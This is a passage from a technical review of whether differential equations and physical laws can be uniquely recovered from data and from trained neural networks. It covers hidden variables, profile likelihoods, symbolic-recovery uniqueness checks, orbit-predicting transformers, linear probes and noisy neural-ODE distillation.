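Knowledge about the shape of f can help more. If f must level off at high X, only d = 0.5 is possible, because any other value gives f a linear term that keeps rising or falling. If f only has to never decrease, values of d below 0.5 are ruled out, but values above it remain possible. Requiring f to be non-negative helps little in this simulation, because X rises throughout, from 0.18 to about 1.2. Production therefore exceeds decay at every observed state, so f would be positive even with d = 0.

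### Eliminating the variables that nobody measured

When some variables are hidden, it is harder to see what the data determine. Loman and colleagues use differential algebra, which combines the equations until only measured variables and their derivatives remain. One of their models has two substances that activate each other:

dX₁/dt = f(X₂) − cX₁

dX₂/dt = X₁ − dX₂

Suppose the instruments record only X₂, and f, c and d are unknown. Writing a dot for each time derivative, the second equation gives

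X₁ = Ẋ₂ + dX₂, and so Ẋ₁ = Ẍ₂ + dẊ₂

Substituting both into the first equation removes X₁:

Ẍ₂ = −(c + d)Ẋ₂ + f(X₂) − cdX₂

With trajectories from many starting points, X₂ and its rate of change vary independently, so perfect data determine only the coefficient c + d and the function f(X₂) − cdX₂. For example, if the true values are c = 0.8 and d = 0.3, then c = 0.6 and d = 0.5 fit the data equally well once 0.06X₂ is added to f. The sum is the same, and the added term offsets the increase in the product from 0.24 to 0.30. Swapping c and d changes neither the sum nor the product, so even someone who knew f could not tell which substance decays faster.

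Although f takes X₂ as its input, measuring X₁ instead makes f, c and d all identifiable, provided that f is not a straight line and has no flat stretches, and that d is not zero. Loman and colleagues checked both cases with noise-free simulated data from eight starting points, fitting a small network in place of f. The 25 best fits to X₁ all gave the true function. The fits to X₂ matched the data just as well, but their functions varied widely, mostly by a linear term, and their predictions for X₁ were wrong.

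A hidden variable can also have an arbitrary scale, as the latent coordinates of an autoencoder do. In a predator-prey model, even the predators' death rate can be ambiguous. Suppose an ecologist counts only the prey, and the predators y die at a rate of 1.8. If we replace y with w = √y, the chain rule turns the death term −1.8y into −0.9w. Once both interaction functions are rewritten in terms of w, the model has half the death rate but produces exactly the same prey population over time. Grigorian and colleagues could recover a hidden species in their food chain because a known equation fixed its scale.

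Sometimes a few different functions fit perfect data equally well. If dX/dt = f(X)², then f and −f give the same trajectories. Switching the sign of f on one side of a zero also leaves the trajectories unchanged and keeps the function continuous. For example, f(X) = cosh X − 2 has two zeros, so eight continuous functions fit the data, but only f and −f are smooth.

### Testing finite, noisy data

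Loman and Baker test constants with profile likelihoods. To test d, they fix it at one value, refit everything else (including the network's weights), and record the best log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model explains the data. They repeat this for other values of d to build the profile. Values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. The data determine d well if the profile has a sharp peak, but not if it is flat.

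To test whether data determine a unique function, they train the same model from many random starting weights, keep 100 to 200 good fits, and compare the learned functions. A fit is good if it explains the data at least as well as the true model does. They can check this only because the data are simulated. For real data, one could instead keep the fits whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best, which gave similar results in their tests.

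One test used a version of the activation loop in which both substances decay at the same rate:

dX/dt = A(Y) − dX

dY/dt = X − dY

The true function was A(Y) = 1.1Y³/(Y³ + 2³), an S-shaped curve called a Hill function, and d was 0.5. The function is structurally identifiable from measurements of either variable. Loman and Baker simulated measurements at 20 times from one starting point. The table gives the average distance between the fitted functions.

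| Measured | Noise | Hill function with unknown constants | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 1.01 | 8.70 |
| X and Y | 10% | 0.0006 | 0.129 |
| X and Y | 30% | 0.0006 | 0.161 |

When only X was measured, the fits matched the data but differed in A, d and the hidden Y. The problem came from the limits of the data, since 80 measurements of X with 1% noise were enough to recover both A and d. Measuring Y helped far more than reducing the noise from 30% to 10%.

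Loman and Baker conclude that replacing the Hill function with a network reduces identifiability only slightly in this model. This fairly describes the plotted curves, which lie close to the true curve when both variables are measured. But by their distance measure, the fitted networks differ from one another more than 200 times as much as the fitted Hill functions do.

The loss of accuracy was much larger in a model of an insect population with eggs, larvae and adults, where a network replaced the larval death rate. The estimate of the egg-laying rate also improved more slowly than the estimate of the death-rate function as the data improved. A researcher therefore has to test the constants and the function separately.

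A narrow confidence interval can also be wrong. Loman and Baker simulated an epidemic in which each person's risk of infection grows roughly as the square root of the number infected. They then fitted the standard model, which assumes that the risk is proportional to that number, using only the number infected as data. The fit looked good, but the interval for the recovery rate was narrow and centred on the wrong value. When they replaced the infection rate with a neural network, the profile for the recovery rate was consistent with the true value and hardly any wider than the one from the correct formula.

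### Constraints on the network, and agreement that proves little

Researchers can build prior knowledge of a function into the network's design. To make a function increase with its input, Loman and Baker require all the weights to be positive and use only increasing activation functions. For a decreasing function, they use negative weights and an odd number of layers. To impose bounds, they make the last layer return a number between 0 and 1, then rescale that number to the permitted range.

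A test of this used a chain of four substances, each repressing the production of the next. The data were 50 measurements of the last substance, with 15% noise.

| Repression function | Average distance between fits |
|---|---|
| Hill function with unknown constants | 10.4 |
| Network, decreasing and bounded | 0.744 |
| Network, decreasing | 7.41 |
| Network, non-negative only | 3.66 × 10¹³ |

The last figure is so large that some fitted functions must have taken enormous values where the data did not constrain them. The bounded network succeeded partly because it was given the true function's exact limits, 0.05 and 1.05, as its bounds. The Hill function was given no such bounds, so the comparison does not show that a network is better than the correct formula.

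Loman and Baker warn that close agreement among fits does not prove that a function is unique. Other functions may fit the data equally well but be missed because the network cannot represent them or training does not find them. In the self-activation example, d has no upper limit in theory, but the profile likelihood showed one. They think this limit probably arose because their small networks could not represent the steep lines that large values of d require.

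Fits can be wrong even when they all give similar functions. In the Goodwin oscillator, a three-variable model of gene regulation, neural networks constrained only to be decreasing functions gave similar results in every fit, but those results were wrong at low concentrations. The fitted Hill functions were also wrong there, although they had the correct form.

Averaging the fits, as Grigorian and colleagues did, reduces random differences between networks but does not remove a structural ambiguity. In the self-activation example, averaging several fitted functions and their decay rates gives a pair that fits exactly as well as each of the originals, but there is no reason to think it is the true pair.

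### One solution that satisfies several equations

The structural results above assume as many trajectories as necessary. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, ask what a single observed solution can determine. Take an object whose position follows x(t) = e^(−t). It satisfies

d²x/dt² = −dx/dt

which describes an object slowing down because of drag. It also satisfies

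d²x/dt² = x

which describes an object that a force pushes away from the origin, launched inwards at exactly the speed needed to approach the origin without passing it. The measurements cannot distinguish these laws. Releasing the object from rest at x = 1 would, because it stays there under the first law and accelerates away under the second.

Their main example is a solitary wave in shallow water, which keeps its shape as it travels. The wave satisfies the Korteweg–de Vries equation,

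∂u/∂t = −6u ∂u/∂x − ∂³u/∂x³

but any wave that moves at a constant speed c without changing shape also satisfies

∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x

The second equation is shorter, so a search that favours simplicity will prefer it. A wave of a different height rules it out, because taller solitary waves travel faster and no single value of c fits both. Even then, the data permit

∂u/∂t = −2u ∂u/∂x − (∂u/∂x)³/u²

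which holds for a solitary wave of any height. Ruling out this equation takes different data, such as a record of two waves colliding.

Every case of this kind works the same way. If some expression is zero throughout the data, one can add any multiple of it to the equation without changing the fit. For the wave u = sin(x + t), the expression u² + (∂u/∂x)² − 1 is always zero. The wave therefore satisfies ∂u/∂t = ∂u/∂x and also

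∂u/∂t = ∂u/∂x + u² + (∂u/∂x)² − 1

The equation is unique within a class of formulas only if the class contains no expression, apart from zero itself, that equals zero at every data point. For a one-variable law dx/dt = F(x), any non-constant solution determines F if F is known to be a polynomial, but if F can be any continuous function, the solution leaves it unconstrained at values that x never took. Neural networks are flexible enough that the continuous case is the more realistic description of them.

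Scholl and colleagues turn this into a numerical check. They compute each candidate term at every data point, as SINDy does, and find the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix. This value is zero if some combination of the terms cancels everywhere, in which case the equation is not unique.

Errors in the derivatives can hide the cancellation. For u = exp(x − 3t), the terms u and ∂u/∂x are identical, so the smallest singular value should be zero. With simple finite differences on a grid of 60,000 points, it was 10. Scholl and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with increasingly accurate difference formulas. If the value shrinks exponentially towards zero, they conclude that the equation is not unique.

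A second check covers a much wider class of formulas, including sines and exponentials. It tests whether the candidate variables, such as u and ∂u/∂x, vary independently near at least one point. If they do, no expression in the class can cancel to zero, and the equation is unique. But the variables can't vary independently if they outnumber the coordinates, such as time and position. A single trajectory has only time as a coordinate, so this check cannot confirm a law that involves two or more state variables.

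Either check can confirm uniqueness only among the formulas it covers. When Scholl and colleagues allowed only linear terms for the solitary wave, the check correctly showed that the equation, ∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x, was unique. A researcher looking for the Korteweg–de Vries equation would therefore have received a guarantee of uniqueness for the wrong law. Allowing products of two terms revealed that the equation was not unique.

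Noise makes an ambiguity much harder to detect, because terms that should cancel exactly no longer do. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) derives thresholds that allow for noise and let the check return "undecided". In the paper's tests on linear equations, the check recognised unique equations until the noise level reached 10⁻¹, but recognised ambiguous ones only up to about 10⁻⁵. The thresholds also depend on constants that a researcher must estimate. On real measurements, the check is therefore more likely to confirm a unique equation or return "undecided" than to detect an ambiguous one.

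Sparse equations, which most recovery methods look for, can be harder to determine uniquely. A single trajectory almost always determines a linear system in which every variable affects every other. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2026) proves that when many of the connections are missing, there is a positive probability that a single trajectory does not determine the system. For example, if dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y, a trajectory starting at (1, 2) always has y = 2x, so dx/dt = −y/2 fits just as well. The paper also tests current estimation methods and finds that the methods' inductive biases do not resolve the ambiguity.

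### What can restore uniqueness

More trajectories help when the competing equations agree only along the observed trajectories. In the last example, starting from (1, 1) instead of (1, 2) would rule out dx/dt = −y/2. Loman and Baker give a less obvious case, a gene circuit with three substances and two unknown functions. Measurements of the last substance from one starting point gave wrong predictions for the other two, but measurements of it from four starting points gave good predictions for all three. The second data set was also four times as large, so the variety of starting points may not explain the whole improvement.

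More starting points cannot resolve the self-activation example, because its competing versions agree on every trajectory. The experiment-planning method of Strouwen and Micluța-Câmpeanu looks for experiments on which the candidate formulas disagree, so it would not help either if it could change only the starting point. A separate measurement of d would identify the correct version. In the two-substance loop with only X₂ measured, knowing d gives c from their sum, and then f. Knowing that c and d are equal is also enough, since each is then half the sum.

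Knowing where the hidden variable started is enough too. At time zero, the loop's second equation gives

d = (X₁(0) − Ẋ₂(0)) / X₂(0)

The starting point affects how accurately d can be estimated. Suppose d = 0.3. If the starting values are X₁ = 1.8 and X₂ = 0.1, the initial rate of change is 1.77, and a 1% error in that rate shifts the estimate of d by about 0.18. If they are X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 5, the rate is 0.5, and a 1% error shifts the estimate by only 0.001.

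The structure of a model can also supply the missing information. If the same unknown function appears in two equations, a change to it that other terms can offset in one equation may stop the other from fitting the data. Models of chemical reactions often share functions in this way, because what one substance loses another gains. For predators and prey, it helps to know that the interaction terms are zero when either species is absent. The network then cannot represent part of the predators' death term, because that part would not be zero when there were no prey. Loman and colleagues prove that this condition makes both interaction functions and both constants identifiable when both species are measured. The proof uses the behaviour of each species alone, so an ecologist would want some data on each species without the other.

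An intervention can separate terms that always act together in the undisturbed system. Suppose the drug in the protein example is known to double the decay rate and leaves production unchanged. At any X, it lowers dX/dt by dX. At X = 0.3, dX/dt falls from 0.15 to 0, so d = 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, and f follows from the original data. If the drug instead multiplies the decay rate by an unknown factor r, dX/dt falls by (r − 1)dX, and the experiment determines only (r − 1)d. A drug that stops production completely would avoid this problem, because the protein would then decay at the rate d. Similar experiments would not recover the receiver's missing mass in the graph network example if they recorded only accelerations.

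## Whether an accurate network contains the law

Even when the data determine a unique equation, a network may predict the data accurately without computing anything that resembles that equation. Planetary orbits are a good test because the law is known. Yuan and Liu (2026) point out in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* that an inverse-square force and a spring-like force can produce the same circular orbit. Elongated orbits distinguish the two, because a spring-like force would put the Sun at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus.

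### Accurate orbits, poor forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Transformers usually take discrete symbols called tokens as input, so the group divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. It predicted the next positions from past ones, without being given any masses, velocities or forces.

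The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about 0.00004, compared with 0.04 for a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to output the force on each planet in our solar system, given the true force at 1% of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which made the planet's mass irrelevant. The network only had to learn that the force points towards the Sun and weakens with distance, but its predictions were poor. A simple model that received the true state predicted the forces well by averaging those in the two labelled examples with the most similar states.

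### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail a single task by accident, so the group also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Suppose one record shows a planet at weekly intervals and another shows the same planet every six months, and both end at the same moment. The two inputs look different, but any quantity that depends only on the planet's state at that moment has the same value for both. A network that generalises from the state should therefore predict the same value for both when it learns any such quantity.

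The test has four steps:

1. Create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each data set, the label is a different random linear function of the state, which consists of the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set.
3. Have every copy predict labels for the same new inputs, and measure how similar the predictions are for each pair of inputs.
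4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

If m_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D, the similarity of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −(1/100) Σ_D [m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ)]²

A network that generalises from the state should give about the same similarities as the oracle. The orbit network did not. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

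The probe has an advantage over examining activations because it does not depend on how the network stores the state. But someone has to propose a state to test, so the probe can reject Newton's variables without revealing what the network uses instead. Vafa and colleagues found a clue when they fine-tuned a network trained on Othello move sequences to reconstruct the board. The network often misplaced pieces, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training on next moves seems to have preserved the information needed to predict moves and little else.

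### Five formulas from one network

To see what law of gravity the orbit network implied, the group fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated star–planet systems. They then ran PySR on its predictions for another 1,000 systems, using the two masses and the distance r as variables. They repeated the search five times, each with a different random sample of 1,000 predictions.

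| Sample | Formula from the network's predictions | Formula from the oracle's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) | m₁m₂/r² |

(All formulas are up to a constant factor.)

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. More likely, no short formula in these variables fits the predictions, so each search returned a different poor fit. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples are random draws from the same test set, so only the result of the search changed. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 omit the distance r, and their values vary by less than a factor of two, while distance alone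 can change the true force almost 20,000-fold.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses while the network received only positions, which a planet's own mass barely affects. A typical planet in these simulations moves its star by about 1/200 of a bin. A network that applied Newton's law perfectly could therefore predict the orbit but could not determine the size of the force. To help with this, the group included two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, but the network would still have had to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems.

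Another of their experiments avoids this problem by training a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies move visibly, so both masses can be inferred from their positions. The search returned m₁/e^r, which decreases with distance, as it should. But between r = 10 and r = 20 it falls by a factor of 22,000, while the true force falls by a factor of four. Together with the solar-system test, this is good evidence that the networks had not learned features from which the force is easy to compute.

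Failing this test does not prove that the force was absent from the original network. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a formula fitted afterwards describes a different network from the one that predicted the orbits. A model can also fail this kind of test even if it contains the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions along an orbit and the size of the force at 10 of the 450 time points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor, although all three can output Newton's law when prompted.

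### Coarse positions and accumulating errors

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, ICML 2026) offers an explanation for the failure and a way to fix it. Its main tool is the linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to a chosen quantity. An R² near 1 means the quantity is easy to read from those numbers.

The orbit network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These are random before training, so the network starts with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network's lists for position and found an R² of only about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. They argue that a network that represents position this inaccurately cannot compute distances reliably, and so cannot compute the gravitational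 force.

The argument is incomplete because the same network predicts positions far more accurately than that, so it must have finer information about position than a linear probe of these lists can find. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly, but they show that other settings can produce a good linear map. In tests on simple sine waves, fewer bins and more data both improved the map. Their fitted formula implies that twice as many bins require about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

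Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but it predicted less well than with bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to accumulating error. When the network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own slightly wrong outputs as inputs, and the simulated planet may fall into the Sun or fly away. Rounding to bins limits this drift.

To address this, they added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, which teaches the network to recover from small errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks with continuous coordinates predicted better than networks with bins at every training set size they tried. However, this alone did not make the force precisely readable.

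### Two past positions or a hundred

What mattered most for the force was how many past positions the network could use. For a small time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

**r**ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ᵢ − **r**ᵢ₋₁ − GM Δt² **r**ᵢ/|**r**ᵢ|³

where **r**ᵢ is the planet's position at step i, G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. Two past positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that GM is known.

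Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different limits on the number of past positions they could use, then probed them for the gravitational force and for the shape and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probe.

| Past positions | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it seems to compute the force, as in Newton's description. Histories of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

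In these simulations, GM was 1 for every orbit, but in Vafa and colleagues' simulations the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten. Two positions would not determine the next one in that case, because a network would need at least a third to infer the star's mass. Limiting the history to two positions would therefore not be enough to fix the original network.

### A different description that is also correct

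Kepler's description is correct for these orbits, so a network that uses it has learned something true. But a formula distilled from its internal calculation would probably be the equation of an ellipse,

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos(θ − θ₀))

where a is half the length of the orbit, e measures how elongated it is and θ₀ gives its orientation. Like the cosine for a mass on a spring, this describes solutions and does not generate them.

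Choosing the network with the best forecasts would not lead a researcher to Newton's law either. The networks with longer histories made smaller errors over long predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse fit being less sensitive to noise. That advantage might disappear if something, such as a collision, suddenly changed the planet's velocity. After two steps, a network that uses two positions would have only the new motion in its input, but one that uses a hundred would still be fitting a single ellipse to positions from two orbits. Liu and colleagues expect networks that learn the mechanism to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

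A researcher could still recover Newton's law from the outputs of either network. Rearranging the approximation above gives

(**r**ᵢ₊₁ − 2**r**ᵢ + **r**ᵢ₋₁)/Δt² ≈ −GM **r**ᵢ/|**r**ᵢ|³

The left side can be computed from only two past positions and the predicted next one. If the predictions are accurate enough, symbolic regression on the left side should find the right side, whether the network computes a force or an ellipse. The formula would be evidence about planets, as the researcher wanted, but not about how the network works.

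This would be difficult with the original orbit network. At 1 AU from a Sun-like star, gravity shifts a weekly prediction by about one bin from a straight line, so rounding would hide most of the effect. The half-yearly records would work better for distant planets, because at 10 AU gravity shifts a half-yearly prediction by about seven bins.

### What a linear probe can establish

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to decide in advance to look for forces and ellipses, and that they extracted no equation. A researcher studying an unknown system would not know which quantities to probe for. The team suggests adding symbolic regression to search the network's internal numbers automatically.

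A network may also encode a quantity without using it to make predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe read the energy from its activations with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the energy with the value from a different state. If the network had used that value, its prediction should have changed accordingly, but the correlation between the change in encoded energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. They found the same for a planet's energy, which a probe read with an R² of 0.80, and for one layer of Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters.

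Their test changes only one direction in the activations, so it can miss a quantity that the network stores in several places. The result is also unsurprising for energy, because a network can compute a pendulum's next state without it. Liu and colleagues' two-position network, by contrast, very likely does use the force, because it has to compute little besides straight-line motion and the force's effect on it. Whether the network uses the ellipse parameters is less certain, and changing them inside the network would be a useful test.

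Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, looked for a physical quantity without specifying it in advance. Bao trained three copies of the DreamerV3 network on video of a frictionless pendulum, then searched for a polynomial in the network's internal variables that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. The resulting polynomials had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the pendulum's energy.

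Six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.908, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence of learning. Two other results are more convincing. The search found no comparable quantity in networks trained on a pendulum with friction, whose energy is not constant. When Bao forced the trained networks to keep their polynomial constant during long predictions, the errors fell by about 3% in all three. Keeping random polynomials constant usually made the errors much larger, though for one network several of them reduced the errors more than the energy-like polynomial did.

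This avoids guessing the quantity, but the result is not a readable law. Each polynomial has up to 1,819 terms in 12 internal variables that have no physical names. Bao recognised the quantity as energy by comparing the result with the known formula.

### Replacing transformer layers with formulas

Another approach is to distill a large network layer by layer, which Tan and colleagues tried with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block that takes and returns 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression. They therefore reduced the inputs to 32 combinations and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. PySR then searched for a formula for each output.

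They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. The next table shows how much it rose when they replaced the least important blocks, removed them, or kept them but reduced their inputs and outputs in the same way.

| Blocks changed | Formulas | Reduction only | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
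| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |

For up to three blocks, reducing the dimensions accounted for essentially all of the loss, and the formulas added nothing to it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the reduction is the main obstacle. With seven blocks, the formulas did better than the original blocks with reduced inputs and outputs, so the losses do not simply add up. Among the single layers, the second was an exception. The reduction alone raised perplexity by 4.8 there, but the formulas raised it by 1,982.

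Replacing seven blocks with formulas made the model 18.7% faster, which may be useful, but the result is much weaker as an explanation of the model. Removing the least important block raises perplexity by 0.57, and the formulas prevent only about a fifth of that increase. Their variables are also mixtures of 1,536 internal numbers, so even an exact formula would be hard to interpret.

### Large physics models

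As of late 2026, nobody appears to have extracted a governing equation from a large pretrained physics model. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, studied Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 19 kinds of simulation, mostly of fluids. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express the activations of one middle layer as 22,528 features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features related to enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling.

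The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy in a simulation of fluid layers sliding past each other. But about 10% of the features passed the threshold for statistical significance, so the correlation did little to identify a meaningful one. Some features behaved consistently for a while and then changed completely from one time step to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no clear match between the features and the standard ways of decomposing such a flow, although its equations are well known. They examined only one layer of the network, so the physics could be clearer in another.

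Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to the orbit problem in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, using a transformer of almost the same size and 7,000 bins. They added different kinds of physical guidance during training, then fine-tuned each network on 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored each predicted force direction by its cosine with the true direction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is a right angle. The network without guidance averaged 0.337. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and learned how its internal representation of each body should change over time, averaged 0.544, equivalent to a constant error of about 57 degrees. The result comes from one training run, and they did not search for a formula.

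In these experiments, networks that forecast more accurately did not always learn forces more accurately. Training the network to also output angular momentum reduced its average forecasting error over five runs from 0.86 to 0.14, but had mixed effects on how well it learned forces.

The graph networks that did yield Newton's law had a separate part for the force between two bodies, which gave the formula search an obvious target. Tan and colleagues suggest that networks without such constraints may spread one function across several components, leaving no single component with a formula worth finding. *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*, a 2026 study of a purpose-built climate component, uses a quick check that could save much of this effort by training an ordinary network to predict how the learned variables change before searching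 for formulas. If a flexible network cannot do this from the chosen inputs, symbolic regression on the same inputs will not succeed either.

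## Noise, weak terms and prediction outside the training data

Researchers can fit an equation directly to noisy measurements of an unknown system, so training a network first makes sense only if it leads to a better equation. Converting the network to an equation is useful only if the equation is easier to understand than the network or predicts better in new conditions.

### Direct search against search through a network

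Ioannou and colleagues compared the direct and indirect routes on their simulated bacteria. The model has three variables. ψ is the mass of free amino acids relative to protein, φ is the share of protein that belongs to ribosomes (which make new protein), and χ is the share of protein production that goes into ribosomes. After a switch to a new nutrient, the cells follow

dψ/dt = 3.78(0.55 − φ) − λ − λψ

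dφ/dt = λ(χ − φ)

dχ/dt = 6(ψ/(ψ + 0.161) − χ)

where λ is the growth rate. For the direct route, PySR received the three variables, λ and finite-difference derivatives from one switch, sampled every 0.01 hours. For the indirect route, the group trained a neural ODE on twelve switches, with ten measurements an hour over the first two hours of each, and ran PySR on the network's output. In the noisy version, each measurement was off by up to 5%.

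| Data | Equations found directly | Equations found through the neural ODE |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 5% noise | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The network helped when the data were noisy but made the results worse when they were clean. Its best result on noisy data was 5.93(ψ/(ψ + 0.160) − χ) for the third equation, which the direct search missed. Both constants were within 1.2% of the true values.

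The count of two includes the second equation, whose true form was on the Pareto front but scored lower than (1.133 + χ)(χ − φ) plus a tiny constant. Someone who did not know the answer and trusted the score would have recovered only one equation from the noisy data.

The comparison also favours the network because its training data covered twelve switches, while the direct search used data from one. These were small tests on synthetic data, and Ioannou and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

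### The network as a noise filter

A rough calculation shows why the direct search struggled with the first equation. ψ settles at about 0.031, so an error of up to 5% has a standard deviation of about 0.0009. Dividing the difference between two such measurements by 0.02 hours gives an error of about 0.064 in the derivative, which is nearly as large as the derivative's typical value of about 0.07.

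A neural ODE avoids these quotients. Its solver produces a smooth trajectory through the scattered measurements, and one vector field has to fit all twelve switches, so much of the random error averages out. Kötz and colleagues give the same reason for distilling a neural ODE: it supplies smooth derivatives at any spacing.

Other methods smooth data too. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, ran SINDy and PySR on simulated data with up to 20% noise. They estimated derivatives either by finite differences or with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a low-order polynomial to a short moving window and differentiates it. With the filter, both methods tolerated more noise before they failed. Ioannou and colleagues used plain finite differences for the direct route, so their result is good evidence that smoothing helps, but not that a network works better than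 a simpler smoother.

Hu and colleagues also tested their method on noisy data from systems of many interacting units. Their error stayed close to zero down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, where the noise is about 3% of the signal. They suggest that fitting a network may explain this robustness. Their networks learned from finite differences, so the averaging of noise during fitting does not depend on a solver. On the sine-Gordon equation, the version of SINDy that integrates noisy data also handled noise well, without a network.

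The most useful experiment would be to apply a neural ODE, a Savitzky–Golay filter and an integrating regression to the same twelve noisy switches, then run the same formula search on each. Ioannou and colleagues did not try this.

### A small term that disappears into a constant

Neither route recovered the first equation from the noisy data. The search on the network's output returned 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ, the formula seen earlier, in which a lower constant replaces the term −λψ. This term represents the dilution of the free amino acids as the cells grow and contain more protein. It averages only 0.045, compared with 2.079 for the equation's constant (3.78 × 0.55).

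The constant drops by 0.073, which is 0.028 more than the average dilution of 0.045. About 0.018 of that excess offsets the smaller coefficient of φ, and the rest is probably network error. The substitution works while dilution stays near its average. If ψ rose to 0.3 while λ was 1.5, dilution would be 0.45, ten times the amount included in the constant.

Gallo and colleagues give a rule for how much data it takes to detect a term like this. The number of samples needed to tell two equations apart grows as σ²/D, where σ² is the variance of the error in the derivatives and D is the average squared difference between the equations over the visited states. Halving the term quarters D, so detecting it takes four times as many samples. A constant in the equation without the term can match the term's average, so only the term's variation around that average counts towards D.

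Using knowledge of the system can be an easier remedy than collecting more data. Any quantity measured relative to protein is diluted at the rate λ, so a biologist could write the term −λψ into a universal differential equation and let the network learn the rest.

### A ratio that looks like a constant

All the results in the table depend on PySR receiving λ as an input. In the model, λ is itself a function of the state:

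λ = 10.04φψ/(ψ + 0.005)

When Ioannou and colleagues withheld λ, the direct search found only the third equation, even without noise. The main reason is that ψ averaged 0.04, eight times the constant in the ratio ψ/(ψ + 0.005). At that average the ratio is 0.89, and doubling ψ raises it only to 0.94. Over most of the data, λ is therefore nearly proportional to φ, and including ψ improves the fit very little.

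The third equation contains a ratio of the same form, with 0.161 in place of 0.005. Doubling ψ from 0.04 to 0.08 raises this ratio from 0.20 to 0.33, so its shape is easy to see in the data. Seeing the shape of the other ratio would require measurements with ψ near 0.005, where that ratio falls to one half. Laboratories can measure the growth rate λ, so supplying it is reasonable. But nobody can run the recovered equations forward without a formula for λ.

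*ERBench* gives a simpler example of a hidden term, the logarithm in x² + log x. At x = 100 it adds 4.6 to 10,000, so slight noise hides it, although it could be very important to the science.

In the extreme case, the data contain no information about a term. Gallo and colleagues studied this with Lorenz-84, a three-variable model of the atmosphere that settles at a rest point, repeats a loop or becomes chaotic, depending on the value of one constant. When the model settled at a rest point, SINDy and PySR did poorly with any amount of data, even when restricted to the true terms. When it followed a large loop or was chaotic, both recovered the equations almost perfectly from about 2,100 noise-free samples.

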